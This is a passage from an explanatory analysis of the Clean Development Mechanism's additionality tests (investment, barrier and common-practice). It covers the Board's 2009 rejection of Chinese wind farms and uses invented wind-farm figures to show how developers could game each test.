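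But the two presentations can contain the same facts, because banks and owners judge a project differently. A bank wants to know whether it will get its money back. Suppose our wind farm borrows half its construction cost at 5% over 15 years. It then owes the bank CNY 19.3m a year and earns CNY 37m, so the bank can reasonably call it viable without credits. The owners, who want a return of 8%, can just as reasonably call it unattractive.

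Different values for the same input are harder to excuse. If a developer tells the bank to expect 110,250 MWh a year and tells the Board 105,000, at least one of the figures is misleading. The figure given to the bank deserves more trust because the bank stands to lose money if the forecast is wrong and will usually check it with some care, though the developer might still have inflated it to look profitable.

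Haya's findings and Ghosh's remark are the strongest evidence that developers manipulated the test, because they come from people who dealt with the figures. They show that some Indian developers did so, but not how many. Scientific American reported that the cable revealed most Indian projects should not have qualified, but what people in the business told diplomats is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Finding out how many developers manipulated the test would require the loan files of a representative set of projects.

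Lying was also fairly safe under the CDM. According to Cames and colleagues, it never required developers to confirm that the information they submitted was true, whereas two private programmes, the Verified Carbon Standard and the Climate Action Reserve, do. They recommend a formal declaration, since a false one may have consequences under national law. This would probably deter developers who keep two different output forecasts, but not those who pick the most pessimistic of several defensible figures. Haya wanted to stop testing projects one by one, which she calls "essentially subjective and inaccurate" in a passage quoted by Carbon Market Watch (2010).

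### Which payments count

The result can also depend on which payments a developer includes. Indian hydropower is a disputed case. Plants there commonly have to give the host state a royalty of free electricity, usually 12% of their output. If a plant had the same finances as the wind farm whose developer privately expects a return of 8.6%, giving away 12% of its output would cut the return to 6.2%, turning a failure into a pass at a benchmark of 8%.

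If the plant gets nothing for the royalty power, 6.2% is the correct figure. But if the price other customers pay includes compensation for the royalty, the developer should count that compensation too. Deducting the free power without counting the compensation would charge the project for a cost its customers bear. The arithmetic alone does not show which treatment is right, and a developer may choose the wrong one in good faith.

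Subsidies are even harder, because the government that pays them can change them. In 2009 this led to an open conflict between the Board and China, the largest seller of credits.

### The dispute over Chinese wind tariffs

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, sets the tariff a wind farm receives for its power. In 2009 the Board noticed that tariffs in some provinces had fallen. According to *Making Carbon Offsets Work in the Developing World*, a Stanford report by He and Morse, the Board was concerned that China might be lowering tariffs to make its wind farms pass the additionality test, so that foreign buyers of credits would pay for support the government would otherwise have provided.

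The wind farm example shows why the NDRC might be tempted to cut tariffs to help projects pass. At a tariff of CNY 0.54 per kWh, the farm would earn a return of just over 8% and fail the test. If the NDRC cuts the tariff to CNY 0.50, the return drops to 6.7% and the farm passes. Its customers save CNY 4.2m a year, and foreign buyers who pay CNY 100 per credit more than make up the owners' loss. Customers and owners both gain, but the buyers use the credits to emit more, even though the farm would have gone ahead at the old tariff.

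Lex de Jonge, the Board's chairman, told Point Carbon that the Board did not know whether China was cutting tariffs to get money from the CDM or for some other reason, according to He and Morse. A fall in turbine prices would be an obvious other reason, because it can allow a lower tariff without leaving investors worse off. A 10% fall in our wind farm's construction cost would allow a 7% cut in the tariff with no change in the return. The Board therefore asked for a quantitative assessment of whether the tariff changes had altered investors' incentives.

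It was not satisfied with the answers. At a meeting in Copenhagen from 30 November to 4 December 2009, just before the UN climate conference there, the Board turned down ten Chinese wind farms. In February 2010 it corrected the record: it had registered two of the ten and rejected eight. The CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-first meeting Report Corrigendum* (2010) names the eight:

- Heilongjiang Fujin Phase II
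- Heilongjiang Yilan Hezuolinchang
- Yichun Xiaochengshan
- Inner Mongolia Siziwangqi Bayin'aobao
- Inner Mongolia Bayannaoer Chuanjingsumu
- Huadian Kulun
- Guohua Tongliao Kezuo Zhongqi Phase I
- Liaoning Changtu Quantou

Each time, the reason was essentially that the developer and the auditor had not supplied the assessment the Board needed to judge whether the tariff was suitable. For Huadian Kulun and the two farms the Board registered, the Board would also have accepted evidence that the tariff belonged to the national policies its rules treat separately. The Board did not find in any of these decisions that China had manipulated anything.

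At its next meeting, the Board approved 32 Chinese wind farms and rejected six more, bringing the rejections to 14, according to Murray's *CDM crackdown continues as board rejects fresh Chinese wind projects*. One of the six was in Dongning, Heilongjiang province. The CDM Executive Board's *Review of the Project Activity* again refers to the request for a quantitative assessment.

Li Gao of the Chinese delegation in Copenhagen called the Board's decisions "irrational, non-transparent and unfair", according to China Daily (2009). Electricity Forum's *Developers baffled by Chinese wind farm rejections* reports that credits worth about €1.4 billion were at stake. It quotes a manager at EcoSecurities, a large CDM developer that had about ten Chinese wind farms waiting for a decision, as saying that the Board had set "a very dangerous precedent".

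The Global Wind Energy Council (GWEC), an industry body, and the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) objected in a joint statement, which Evwind's *CDM Executive Board turns against renewable energy development* reproduces. They complained that the Board was applying a nonexistent rule and that developers could not have foreseen the question when they planned their projects. Reinforced Plastics' *CDM executive board turns against renewable energy development* reports that GWEC's secretary general, Steve Sawyer, also disputed the facts, saying that tariffs had been stable or rising since 2006 and that nobody had ever substantiated the claim against China.

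IETA added that the Board should question the Chinese government, which sets the tariffs, instead of the developers. This complaint is reasonable, since a wind company can't prove what the NDRC intended. But the Board had asked how the tariffs affected investors, which a developer could at least estimate from published tariffs and its own costs. It also seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell the credits.

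### Did China lower its tariffs to get credits?

He and Morse think China did not lower wind power tariffs to help projects pass the investment test. *Lessons from controversy (2)* (2010), the second part of their Dialogue Earth article, reports that tariffs in the 143 project design documents ranged from CNY 0.4 to CNY 0.8 per kWh, with no clear downward trend. It also reports that the Chinese government repeatedly denied taking the CDM into account. *Overcoming imperfections* (2010), Morse and He's article for Point Carbon, adds that wind farms in the CDM received about CNY 0.54 per kWh on average, roughly one and a half times the average price of power sold to the grid in 2008.

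This is good evidence against a general cut in tariffs, but weaker evidence against the Board's actual suspicion, which concerned certain provinces. Morse and He also plotted the tariffs by province, but all 143 projects in their sample had already been registered. The sample therefore excludes the farms that the Board rejected, whose tariffs had looked suspicious.

China's subsidy per wind turbine probably stayed about the same from 2005 to 2008. Morse and He point out that the total subsidy for wind power rose 7.6-fold over that period, from CNY 314m to CNY 2,380m, but wind capacity was nearly doubling every year, which comes to almost eightfold over three years. This fits the view that China had not withdrawn its support, but it had not become more generous either.

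The two researchers also argue that the CDM was too small to influence policy, because it brought in only about CNY 1bn in 2009, when total investment in Chinese wind power was CNY 130bn. But a government setting a tariff would compare income from credits with the subsidy it pays, not with total investment. That CNY 1bn is more than 40% of the 2008 subsidy, which is large enough for a government to notice.

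So China had a motive, but nobody has shown that it acted on that motive. Morse and He reach much the same conclusion, and say it was nearly impossible to find out under the existing test whether China had.

### What a return means when the state owns the investor

The more important part of He and Morse's argument holds whether or not China cheated. They calculate that, on average, a tariff increase of 11.35% would have made a registered Chinese wind farm non-additional. The NDRC set the tariff and never specified what return it considered reasonable, so in effect it also decided, intentionally or not, which wind farms were additional. Under the investment test, a government decision therefore counted as information about the market.

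Letting wind companies bid for projects did not solve the problem, because the low bids of state-owned companies influenced the tariffs that the NDRC later set for whole regions.

State-owned power companies could also afford to lose money. In 2008, coal was so expensive and power prices were so tightly capped that China's five largest generators lost CNY 40bn between them. According to Morse and He, they treated this as a "policy loss" for the government to cover. A company that keeps its coal plants running on those terms may well accept a poor return on a wind farm too, and that farm would pass the test with honest figures.

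The problem extends beyond China and beyond wind power. Governments were building large dams for their own reasons long before the CDM. Private firms also have motives that a calculation of returns doesn't capture. Cames and colleagues give the example of a company that may choose a natural gas boiler over a coal one, despite the higher fuel bill, because it costs less to install and is more flexible to run. They describe such motives as perhaps the most fundamental objection to the investment test, and the hardest to prove or disprove.

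Returns may still matter in a state-run power sector. Low tariffs discouraged private investors in Chinese wind, and even a state company has a limited budget and may build more wind farms if they lose less money. The Chinese government maintained that wind power would not have grown so quickly without the CDM. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show which farms needed the credits, and the Board had to decide farm by farm.

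The decision would have been hard even with better data on tariffs. If the Board counts China's subsidy as income, a generous tariff disqualifies wind farms, and governments have a reason to keep support low. If it ignores the subsidy, it credits wind farms that the subsidy would have paid for anyway. *Addressing carbon Offsetters' Paradox* (He and Morse, 2013) is named after this dilemma. The same problem arises in any programme that rewards people only for doing more than they otherwise would, because it gives them a reason to do less without the reward.

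As a short-term remedy, they suggested using independent power producers as the benchmark. These companies supplied only about a tenth of China's electricity but operated largely by market rules, although the NDRC had to approve their tariffs. Their returns would be better evidence of what investors want than an unexplained figure from 2002, but weak evidence about a state company with orders to build. They also suggested relying less on returns and more on a strengthened barrier test.

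## What does the barrier test ask, and why did it lose credibility?

He and Morse wanted the Board to put more weight on barriers, but developers came to rely on them less. The barrier test was the most common way to show additionality in the CDM's early years, but after 2010 hardly any project used it alone.

Under the barrier test, a developer who cites an obstacle other than a poor return does not have to calculate the return. This suited developers whose projects looked profitable.

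### What the developer has to show

The flowchart in version 7 of the Clean Development Mechanism tool, together with the rules attached to it, comes down to four questions:

- Does the barrier exist?
- Would it prevent the project if the developer could not sell credits?
- Does it leave at least one alternative open?
- Would registration under the CDM help to overcome it?

A hypothetical sugar mill wants to burn cane waste in a high-pressure boiler and sell the electricity, but nobody nearby knows how to run one. To pass the barrier test, the mill must show that this shortage of skills would stop it from buying the high-pressure boiler but not an ordinary low-pressure one. If the shortage ruled out both, it would not explain why the mill would choose the less efficient boiler. The mill must also show that registration would help overcome the shortage, perhaps by making a foreign supplier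 willing to send engineers.

According to Cames and colleagues, a large project can cite several types of barrier. An investment barrier means that the developer can't raise the money, for example because no bank will lend for that technology. A technological barrier means that the equipment is riskier than the usual kind, because few companies have used it and its performance is uncertain. Other barriers include weak institutions, poor information and a lack of managers to run the project. Large projects can't cite a low return as a barrier, since the investment test covers that, but small projects can do so under a simpler procedure.

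The developer must document the evidence and interpret it conservatively. Under the CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines for objective demonstration and assessment of barriers* (2009), anecdotes can support a claim but are not sufficient proof. The sugar mill could meet this standard with a survey showing how few people in the region can operate high-pressure boilers. But no survey can show that the mill would have abandoned the project without credits, because that depends on what its managers, who are applying for the credits, would have done.

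### Obstacles that every project faces

Almost every investment runs into obstacles, including the ones that go ahead, so the barrier test is useful only for barriers that projects rarely face if they don't need the credits. Suppose that 100 projects apply, 50 of them need the credits, and all 50 can document a barrier. If 45 of the other 50 can too, 95 projects pass and 53% of them are additional, compared with 50% if the Board approved every project. If only ten of the other 50 can, 60 projects pass and 83% of them are additional.

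Ordinary projects routinely face many of the barriers that developers cited. Schneider (2007) reviewed 93 projects chosen at random from the more than 800 that the Board had registered. He wrote the report, *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, at the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, for the conservation group WWF. About 69 of the 93 projects (74%) used the barrier test, and only a third used the investment test.

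Some developers cited the risk that exchange rates or biomass prices might change. One claimed that storing rice husks "entails risks", although plants around the world have established ways of handling them. Others cited their own management's unwillingness to invest, or said that the return was hard to calculate. One said its main barrier was that the project would not happen without credits, which is what the test is supposed to establish.

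Developers of 61% of the large projects also cited costs as a barrier, although the tool explicitly left costs to the investment test. Among the small projects that used the barrier test, developers of 78% cited costs or access to finance, sometimes without giving any figures or mentioning the project's expected revenue. A developer could claim that a project was too expensive without producing the calculation that the investment test required.

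Of the projects that used the barrier test, 43% gave no evidence for their main barriers, and the same share did not explain why the barriers would have stopped them. Where developers did provide evidence, about a third relied on internal company information. Schneider also found that 39% of the large projects and 71% of the small ones did not explain how the CDM would help. The figure for large projects is more damaging because the rules did not require small projects to explain this.

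Missing evidence in a PDD does not prove that the developer invented the barrier, since the auditor may have seen unpublished documents. But only 6% of the audit reports assessed each barrier in detail, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a barrier was real. Schneider concluded that the test, as developers and auditors applied it, was unlikely to separate additional projects from the rest.

Industry representatives also complained that good storytellers could get a project registered, while bad ones might fail with a project that really was additional. Cames and colleagues report that some people in the market went further and claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered by citing barriers.

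### Packaging and copying in India

*Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* (Michaelowa and Purohit, 2007) examined 52 projects the Board had registered by 20 May 2006. Nearly all used the barrier test, and only a third included an investment analysis. Only half identified any alternatives to the project. Without a list of alternatives, a developer can't show that a barrier would leave at least one of them open.

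The two researchers then examined 19 of the projects more closely. Technology was the most common barrier, and only a third of the projects used independent data. According to Schneider's summary, five of the 19 relied on arguments so doubtful that the auditors should have rejected them.

In two case studies, Michaelowa and Purohit considered projects by JSW Steel and Bajaj Auto clearly non-additional. The Board rejected only Bajaj Auto's, whose developer had described the project as attractive without the CDM. They concluded that the "packaging" of information was decisive. Two cases can't establish how the Board usually decided, but if it needed a developer's own admission to reject a project, the test mainly excluded projects whose developers were candid or careless.

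Some Indian developers also carelessly copied text from projects in distant districts into their PDDs, including quotations from villagers and union leaders. Several projects failed in 2005 as a result, according to an account by Michaelowa and Purohit that Chen, Letmathe and Soderstrom (2020) cite in *Reporting Bias and Monitoring in Clean Development Mechanism Projects*. The quotations were about the projects' local effects, so they don't show that any barrier was false. But they do show that some developers were willing to attribute one village's words to another, and anecdotes about barriers are just as easy to copy.

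### A stricter test for profitable projects

In 2008 the Board considered making the test harder for projects that would be highly profitable without credits. The *Proposal for an enhanced barrier test for project activities*, from the Board's advisers on the CDM Meth Panel, explains that the developer of such a project may be able to spend some of the profit on removing the barrier. The barrier is therefore a poor reason to grant credits.

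The stricter test would have applied only to developers who relied on barriers alone. The panel suggested starting with new industrial plants that use waste, waste gas or waste heat to make a product or energy. Their developers would have had three ways to pass:

- show that the project was the first of its kind in the country or region;
- show that at least one barrier would not yield to the project's own high income but would yield to the CDM;
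- provide independent evidence that lenders or investors put up the money only after taking the benefits of the CDM into account.

The CDM Executive Board sought public comments from 6 August to 3 September 2008 and received 29, which its *Call for public inputs on the proposal for an enhanced barrier test* (2008) groups by question. Much of the argument was over what "highly profitable" means. One commenter proposed a payback period of 18 months or less. EcoSecurities, a CDM developer, replied in effect that no general rule would work, because even the same technology in the same country can earn very different returns. For example, a plant that replaces electricity its owner would have bought from the grid usually earns more than one that sells to the grid. The International Emissions Trading Association pointed to Zimbabwe, where inflation was so high that a return of 1,000,000% a year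 would not necessarily have been good.

Another commenter, P. Ananthanarayanan, doubted that any developer considered credit income when first conceiving a project, because registration was so slow and uncertain. He was arguing against further screening, which he feared would discourage green investment. But if he was right, the credits were a bonus for projects that companies had already thought of for other reasons, and the case for screening was stronger than the panel had argued.

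The flowchart in version 7 of the tool has no separate branch for highly profitable projects. But the guidelines on barriers that the Board adopted on 16 October 2009 include two of the panel's ideas: money can remove some barriers, and a loan file can show whether credits mattered.

### Putting a price on a barrier

The Kyoto states had asked the CDM Executive Board for quantitative ways to demonstrate barriers. The most important rule in the Board's guidelines is that if money can remove a barrier, the developer should treat it as a cost in the investment test and not claim it as a barrier. The Board gives a lack of trained staff as an example. A company may find nobody locally who can run a new plant, but most equipment suppliers will train people or send their own operators for a fee.

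The developer of our invented wind farm privately expects a return of about 8.6%, against a benchmark of 8%. Suppose that no local technicians can service the turbines, and that training them costs CNY 1m a year. In a PDD from 2006, the developer could have cited the lack of technicians as a technological barrier without estimating what it would cost. Once the developer has to include the cost of training, net income falls from CNY 40.4m a year to CNY 39.4m, and the return falls from about 8.6% to 8.2%. The farm is still attractive without credits, so the shortage does not prevent the investment. Training would have to cost about CNY 1.7m a year to bring the return down to 8%.

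Costing the barrier works only if the developer reports the other figures honestly. The same developer reports a return of 6.7% in the project design document (PDD). Including the cost of training lowers the return to about 6.4%, and the farm passes the investment test, as it would have without that cost. The guidelines replaced a claim that nobody could check with a calculation that an auditor could at least question, but they also brought in all the weaknesses of that calculation.

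Some risks have no price list, such as the chance that an unfamiliar turbine will break down. For these the developer may calculate the expected yearly loss, L, from the probability of a breakdown in any year, P, and its cost, E:

L = P × E

As a rule of thumb, the barrier is valid if the project's yearly return is less than its expected yearly loss from damage without credits, and more than 1.5 times that loss with them. In the Board's example, an independent expert expects major damage costing $1m once every ten years, an average loss of $100,000 a year. The project must therefore return less than $100,000 a year without credits and more than $150,000 with them.

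This rule is strict enough to reject some projects that are additional. Suppose an investor accepts the risk only if the return is at least 1.5 times the expected loss, L. A project returning $120,000 without credits and $200,000 with them would be acceptable to that investor only with the credits, which makes it additional. It still fails the test because $120,000 is more than L. The result also depends heavily on the expert's estimate of how often the turbine fails. A project that returns $90,000 without credits has a valid barrier if the estimate is once in ten years, but not if it is once in twelve, because L then drops to about $83,000. The guidelines make this method optional and acknowledge that few projects have the data for it.

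Under the guidelines, a developer who claims to have had trouble raising money should show that the lender explicitly took CDM registration into account, or that a buyer paid for a large part of the project in advance in return for future credits. This is much better evidence than a general statement that banks are cautious, because it shows what a lender or buyer with money at stake did. The Indian developers who were telling their banks that their projects were viable without credits would have found it hard to provide.

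Developers must also describe the companies behind a project, since a subsidiary of a multinational may find capital and skilled staff more easily than a small local firm. *Additionality testing differentiating between multinationals and local SMEs*, by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, welcomed this idea in a draft but complained that the quantitative approaches the Kyoto states had asked for were still missing. The Board exempted the least developed countries from the guidelines, on the grounds that projects there generally face serious barriers and have little data to prove it.

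The guidelines also suggest, again as an option, that the developer show that the barrier stopped other projects in similar circumstances. For high-pressure steam technology, the Board would accept evidence that its share of the sector is marginal, for example below 10%. Such evidence is relevant because a barrier that stops companies should leave few of them using the technology. But a low share doesn't prove that a barrier exists. Companies may avoid high-pressure boilers because nobody can run them, or just because the boilers are unprofitable.

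### Did the Board ban the test?

Developers could still use the barrier test after 2007, so Chen and colleagues, who study accounting, are wrong to write that the Board disallowed it that year. Version 3 of the Clean Development Mechanism tool, from February 2007, lets developers use either the investment test or the barrier test, as does version 7, from 2012. The Board also consulted on a stricter barrier test in 2008 and published guidelines on barriers in 2009, which it would have had no reason to do if it had already abolished the test. A draft of version 7 of the CDM's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality*, a related procedure that also picks the baseline, still lists the barrier test as Step 2.

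Elsewhere in the same paper, Chen and colleagues say only that the test fell out of use after 2007. That is closer to the truth but seems at odds with their own data, in which 45.6% of the 2,067 projects analysed, from 2005 to 2012, reported a barrier test.

The sample included only projects that reported both a return and a benchmark, so every project had at least the main elements of an investment test. The 45.6% are therefore developers who added barriers to a calculation, not developers who relied on barriers alone. Cames and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the projects registered before 2010 used the barrier test without an investment analysis, compared with only 1% to 2% from 2010 onwards. Developers still cited barriers after that, but mostly to support a case based on the return.

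The 24% and the 1% to 2% are corrected figures, because developers often put investment analyses under the heading "barrier", especially in PDDs for small projects. Cames and colleagues checked 30 PDDs that a database had recorded as having no investment analysis. They found an investment analysis in 36% of those from before 2010 and in 90% of the later ones, and reduced the totals accordingly. Without the correction, the share falls from 38% before 2010 to 10% in 2010 and 2011, then rises to 14%. Thirty PDDs is a small sample, but the fall is large with or without the correction.

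It is less clear how much of the fall was due to the guidelines. The timing fits, and Cames and colleagues think the guidelines may explain it, perhaps along with better auditing. They cite the episode as an example of a regulator fixing an obvious flaw. But their figures group everything before 2010 together, so they can't show whether developers had already begun to abandon the test in 2008, as Chen and colleagues believe. Part of the fall also came from developers relabelling barriers as costs. A developer who would once have cited a shortage of technicians now entered the cost of training in the investment analysis.

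Chen and colleagues also found that projects with a barrier test reported higher returns than otherwise similar projects without one. They had expected this, because a developer with a second way to qualify has less reason to understate the return. But the causation could also run the other way, because a developer whose return looked too high had more reason to look for barriers.

### Obstacles that a return can't show

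The best reason for keeping some kind of barrier test is that companies do leave profitable projects undone. In the 2008 consultation, the International Emissions Trading Association gave energy efficiency as the main example. Anne Arquit Niederberger of the consultancy Policy Solutions added that plant managers are extremely reluctant to alter equipment that works, even when the investment would soon pay for itself. A proper calculation would count some of the obstacles she listed as costs, such as production lost during installation, but it would not include the managers' reluctance.

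A lack of finance is another real obstacle. Suppose the owners of our wind farm can raise only CNY 300m of the CNY 380m they need, and no bank will lend the rest despite an expected return of 8.6%. If a buyer pays CNY 80m in advance for future carbon credits, the owners can build, and the credits have made possible a project that fails the investment test.

Even then, the barrier may be specific to the company rather than the project. Schneider describes a developer with a poor credit rating who can build a gas-fired power station only with CDM support. If gas power is profitable, another company might have built a similar station on the same site or nearby, and the credits would have changed only who owned it. He therefore advised against accepting company-specific barriers. That seems right for power stations but too strict for a factory upgrading its own process, a case that the investment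 test already treats as an exception.

A lack of skilled staff is even harder to use as a barrier. The guidelines still allow the claim in a country so unstable that no supplier will send trainers at any price. But credits mainly provide money, so if money can't bring in the trainers, credits probably can't either, and a project that faces the same barrier with and without credits is not additional. To pass, a developer needs a barrier that money can't remove but registration can. Such cases were always likely to be rare, though Schneider found a few projects that gave a substantial account of how the CDM had helped, for example by making it possible to work with a technology supplier.

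He also describes a kind of project that suits neither test. A consultant looking for CDM business walks through a factory and spots a way to save energy that the owners had missed. The project is profitable and faces no obstacle once identified, but nobody would have looked for it without the CDM. The developer would have to prove that the owners would never have had the idea themselves.

Cames and colleagues accept that non-financial barriers can stop profitable projects and that an additionality test may consider them. But they recommend removing the barrier test from the tool, because hardly anyone had managed to demonstrate a barrier objectively without converting it into a cost. They would move the rules for costing barriers to the investment test. For projects whose barriers cannot be expressed as a cost, they would rely on data about how widely companies already use the technology.

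## What does the common-practice test count, and how did ordinary projects pass it?

The tool's last step, the common-practice test, already used data on how widely companies use a technology. If companies in a country regularly build wind farms without selling credits, it is hard to believe that the next wind farm needs them. In version 7 of the tool, the Board calls this step a "credibility check" on the earlier steps. Small projects do not have to take the test.

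### Essential distinctions

The test contained no numbers in the tool's early versions. Projects counted as similar if they were in the same country or region, used broadly similar technology, were of a similar size, and faced comparable regulation and access to finance. If similar projects existed, the only question in version 3's flowchart was whether "essential distinctions" between them and the new project "can reasonably be explained".

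A real distinction, such as a subsidy that has since ended, is useful evidence. But the developer also decided which projects counted as similar. In a country with a dozen wind farms, a developer could count only coastal farms of 45 to 55 MW and find none, or count all twelve and find something unusual about each. According to Cames and colleagues, critics such as Schneider objected that the terms were vague enough for any project to pass.

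Some developers can still use this version because the numerical rules that replaced it cover only four broad classes of measure. Version 7 keeps the essential distinctions for industrial gas, transport and forestry projects. A developer who relies on a change in circumstances since the earlier projects must show that the change is "fundamental and verifiable".

### The 2011 formula

According to the UNFCCC (2011), the Board invited comments in July and August 2011 on how to assess common practice. On 29 September it adopted guidelines that included a formula. Within ten days, the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011) had reported on the change under the heading "Not So Good News On Common Practice", and the Project Developer Forum, an industry group, had asked the Board for amendments in *Recommending changes to Annex 12 Guidelines for Common Practice* (Phillips, 2011).

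As Cames and colleagues describe the 2011 guidelines, the developer took four steps:

1. Set a size range from 50% below the project's capacity to 50% above it.
2. Count all the plants in the host country within that range, leaving out registered CDM projects. This is N(all).
3. Count how many of those plants use a different technology. This is N(different).
4. Calculate the share of plants that use similar technology:

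F = 1 − N(different) / N(all)

The project was common practice if F was above 20% and more than three plants used similar technology. It passed the test if either condition was not met.

Take an invented country with 70 power plants in the right size range: 30 that burn coal or gas and 40 wind farms, 34 of them in the CDM. The developer of another wind farm leaves out the 34, so N(all) is 36 and N(different) is 30:

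F = 1 − 30/36 = 17%

Six plants use similar technology, which is more than three, but their share (F) is below 20%, so wind power is not common practice. If the developer also had to count the credited farms, F would be 1 − 30/70, or 57%, and the project would fail the test.

A developer can also pass the test by narrowing the area it covers. If only two wind farms in the developer's province operate without credits, the new one passes however many other plants there are, because a project counts as common practice only when there are more than three such farms.

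The Board revised the guidelines in September 2012 and reissued them as a separate tool in 2015. That tool, *Common practice* (2015), uses the same formula and thresholds, and the UNFCCC still listed it as active in May 2026. But developers of projects that switch technology, including renewable power projects, now count only projects with the same energy source. Read literally, this rule removes the 30 coal and gas plants. N(all) falls to six, N(different) falls to zero and F rises to 100%, so the wind farm that passed in 2011 would now fail.

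Probably not everyone read the text this way. Cames and colleagues describe the 2012 changes to the steps as better explanations of the same rules. The UNFCCC's list of formal requests for clarification includes two from 2023, one about how to interpret N(all) and one about whether to separate power plants by energy source.

Even on the literal reading, a developer can pass by arguing that three of the six wind farms use a different technology, which leaves only three similar ones.

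| How the developer counts | N(all) | N(different) | Similar plants | F | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 rules | 36 | 30 | 6 | 17% | No |
| 2011 rules, but with CDM projects included | 70 | 30 | 40 | 57% | Yes |
| 2015 text, read literally | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% | Yes |
| 2015 text, three wind farms called "different" | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | No |
| 2015 text, one province only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | No |

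On the literal reading, F measures the share of uncredited wind farms that resemble the new one, not how common wind power is. Its value therefore depends heavily on what makes two wind farms different.

### When do two plants use different technologies?

Under the UNFCCC rules, two plants that produce the same thing count as using different technologies if they differ in fuel, raw material or size class (micro, small or large). They also count as different if the investment climate was different when their owners decided to build, for example because of subsidies, laws or access to equipment. The investment-climate criterion, which has nothing to do with technology in the ordinary sense, brings the old "essential distinction" into the formula.

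The last item on the list is "other features", such as a difference of at least 20% in the cost per unit of capacity or output. The invented Chinese wind farm from the earlier sections costs CNY 400m. If a farm of the same capacity cost CNY 500m a few years ago, the new one is 20% cheaper and counts as a different technology, even if the turbines are the same model. The lower cost helps the farm pass the common-practice test, even though it also makes the farm more profitable and less likely to need credits.

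A higher cost also proves little. Cames and colleagues note that a small hydropower plant in the mountains may need more expensive equipment but make up for it because the water falls further. Two of the hydropower developers whose documents they read had relied on a difference in cost. The fuel criterion can mislead too, since a country that has always burned oil in its power plants could switch to natural gas using the same generation technology.

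Some differences between a project and existing plants do matter. If a country has opened a state-run power sector to private investors, plants built before the change are weak evidence of what a private company would do now, and a rule that ignored this would be too crude. But the developer chooses which differences to bring up, and has no reason to look for similarities.

The size range can also remove similar plants from the count. A 400 MW power station is compared only with plants of 200 to 600 MW, although one of 100 MW or 800 MW may use the same equipment and supply the same grid. The range makes even less sense for wind farms, which are collections of identical turbines. If every existing farm in a country has a capacity of 50 MW, the developer of a 101 MW farm has to consider only farms between 50.5 and 151.5 MW, and finds none. Cames and colleagues call the range arbitrary and note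 that the separate rules for first-of-their-kind projects have no such range.

### What 30 developers did

Cames and colleagues read the project design documents and audit reports of 30 registered projects, chosen to be representative. Twenty were in China, and 17 were wind farms. Developers limited the comparison to an area smaller than the country in 24 of the 30 projects, including all 20 in China and all three in India.

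Under the 2015 text, the area in which similar projects are counted should be the whole host country unless the developer can justify an essential distinction between one region and the rest. In the 30 PDDs, developers usually argued that power tariffs, natural resources and labour costs differ from province to province.

Cames and colleagues conclude that the developers' reasoning was questionable, because wind tariffs in both China and India varied with the wind under a national support scheme. From 2009, China's national tariff had four levels, from CNY 0.51 to CNY 0.61 per kWh, depending on how windy the region was. India's tariffs also had four levels based on wind strength, so two sites in one state could receive different prices. If the higher tariffs were meant to compensate for weaker wind, as seems likely, they would have made returns in different provinces more alike. The objection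 has less force for the ten projects that the Board registered before 2010, since most of their developers probably made their decisions before the national tariff existed.

Only three of the 30 developers found a similar project outside the CDM. The narrow comparison areas must have kept that number low, but the PDDs don't show by how much. Even an honest developer would have found none in a province where every new wind farm had applied for credits.

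The evidence was mostly anecdotal. Developers of 20 projects cited public documents such as energy statistics, but these contained nothing about the differences in labour costs, resources and tariffs that supposedly set the province apart. The auditors did not evaluate those claims, and in nine cases they just repeated what the developer had written.

The review can't show how well the formula worked by itself, because the Board registered only 12 of the 30 projects after 2011. Cames and colleagues say that PDDs became more detailed and better structured once the guidelines existed. All 30 projects had also passed the test, so the sample doesn't show how many others it stopped or discouraged.

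### Should projects that already sell credits count?

It makes sense to leave credited projects out, because counting them would end the CDM's support for a technology once that support had made it common. Suppose that no chemical plant would destroy a certain waste gas without credits, and that ten plants do so under the CDM. If those ten counted, the practice would look common and an eleventh plant would fail the test, although it needs credits as much as the others did.

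But leaving the ten out assumes that they needed the credits, which is what the tool is supposed to test. Suppose that two of the 34 credited wind farms in the invented country would have gone ahead anyway. Adding them to the six uncredited ones gives eight of 38 plants, or 21%, which is above the threshold. Leaving out all 34 therefore gives the right answer only if at least 33 of them needed the credits. That is a strong assumption, since Cames and colleagues think most energy projects in the CDM are unlikely to be additional.

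A developer can also remove a wind farm from the count by applying to the CDM. Under the 2011 guidelines, the farm left the count when the Board registered it. Since 2012, it has left when the developer submits the project to an auditor, before anyone has accepted that it is additional. If every new wind farm applies, the share stays at six out of 36 whether the CDM contains 34 wind farms or 3,400. Cames and colleagues point out that wind power could have more than half the market and be highly profitable without ever counting as common practice.

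Nine of the 30 developers used the exclusion as an argument, reasoning that because all comparable plants were in the CDM or waiting to join, their own plant also needed it. But a company that can get credits for a project it would have built anyway will usually apply for them, so applications from every plant are very weak evidence that any particular plant needs the credits.

Counting all credited projects would err in the other direction, at least for the chemical plants. Cames and colleagues cite two compromises. Schneider suggested including CDM projects after a certain period, or once there were a certain number of them. International Rivers, a campaign group, proposed including each project after three years of full operation. Cames and colleagues would count CDM projects by default but allow exceptions in the methodology for a particular technology, such as phasing the projects in.

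The CDM's successor limits how long developers may leave its registered projects out of the count. Under the UNFCCC's *Common practice analysis*, in force since 10 October 2025, they may leave out such a project only if it was registered within the past five years, unless it brings in no revenue or savings apart from credits. If the 34 wind farms belonged to this mechanism and 20 of them had been registered more than five years ago, wind would account for 26 of 56 plants, or 46%.

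The Gold Standard, a private carbon standard, took the opposite approach two months later. Its *Common Practice Analysis* (2025) requires developers to leave every credited project, however old, out of the count of similar projects, so that the result reflects "autonomous market adoption". They must also leave out projects that depend heavily on international climate aid. Credited projects still count towards the total market, which lowers the share further. In the invented country, the share would be six out of 70, or 9%.

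The five-year limit seems the better rule. It can't identify which of the older projects needed credits, but it prevents a technology from being classed as uncommon forever, and it exempts the chemical plants, for which the case for exclusion is strongest. The Gold Standard's rule would be right if carbon programmes had reliably kept out projects that would have happened anyway.

### One threshold for every industry

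The effect of the 20% threshold depends on how many technologies an industry can use. If an industrial process can use only two, both are likely to exceed 20%, and the threshold may be reasonable. But if a power sector used coal, gas, wind, hydropower, biomass and solar in equal shares, each would have about 17%, and none would count as common practice.

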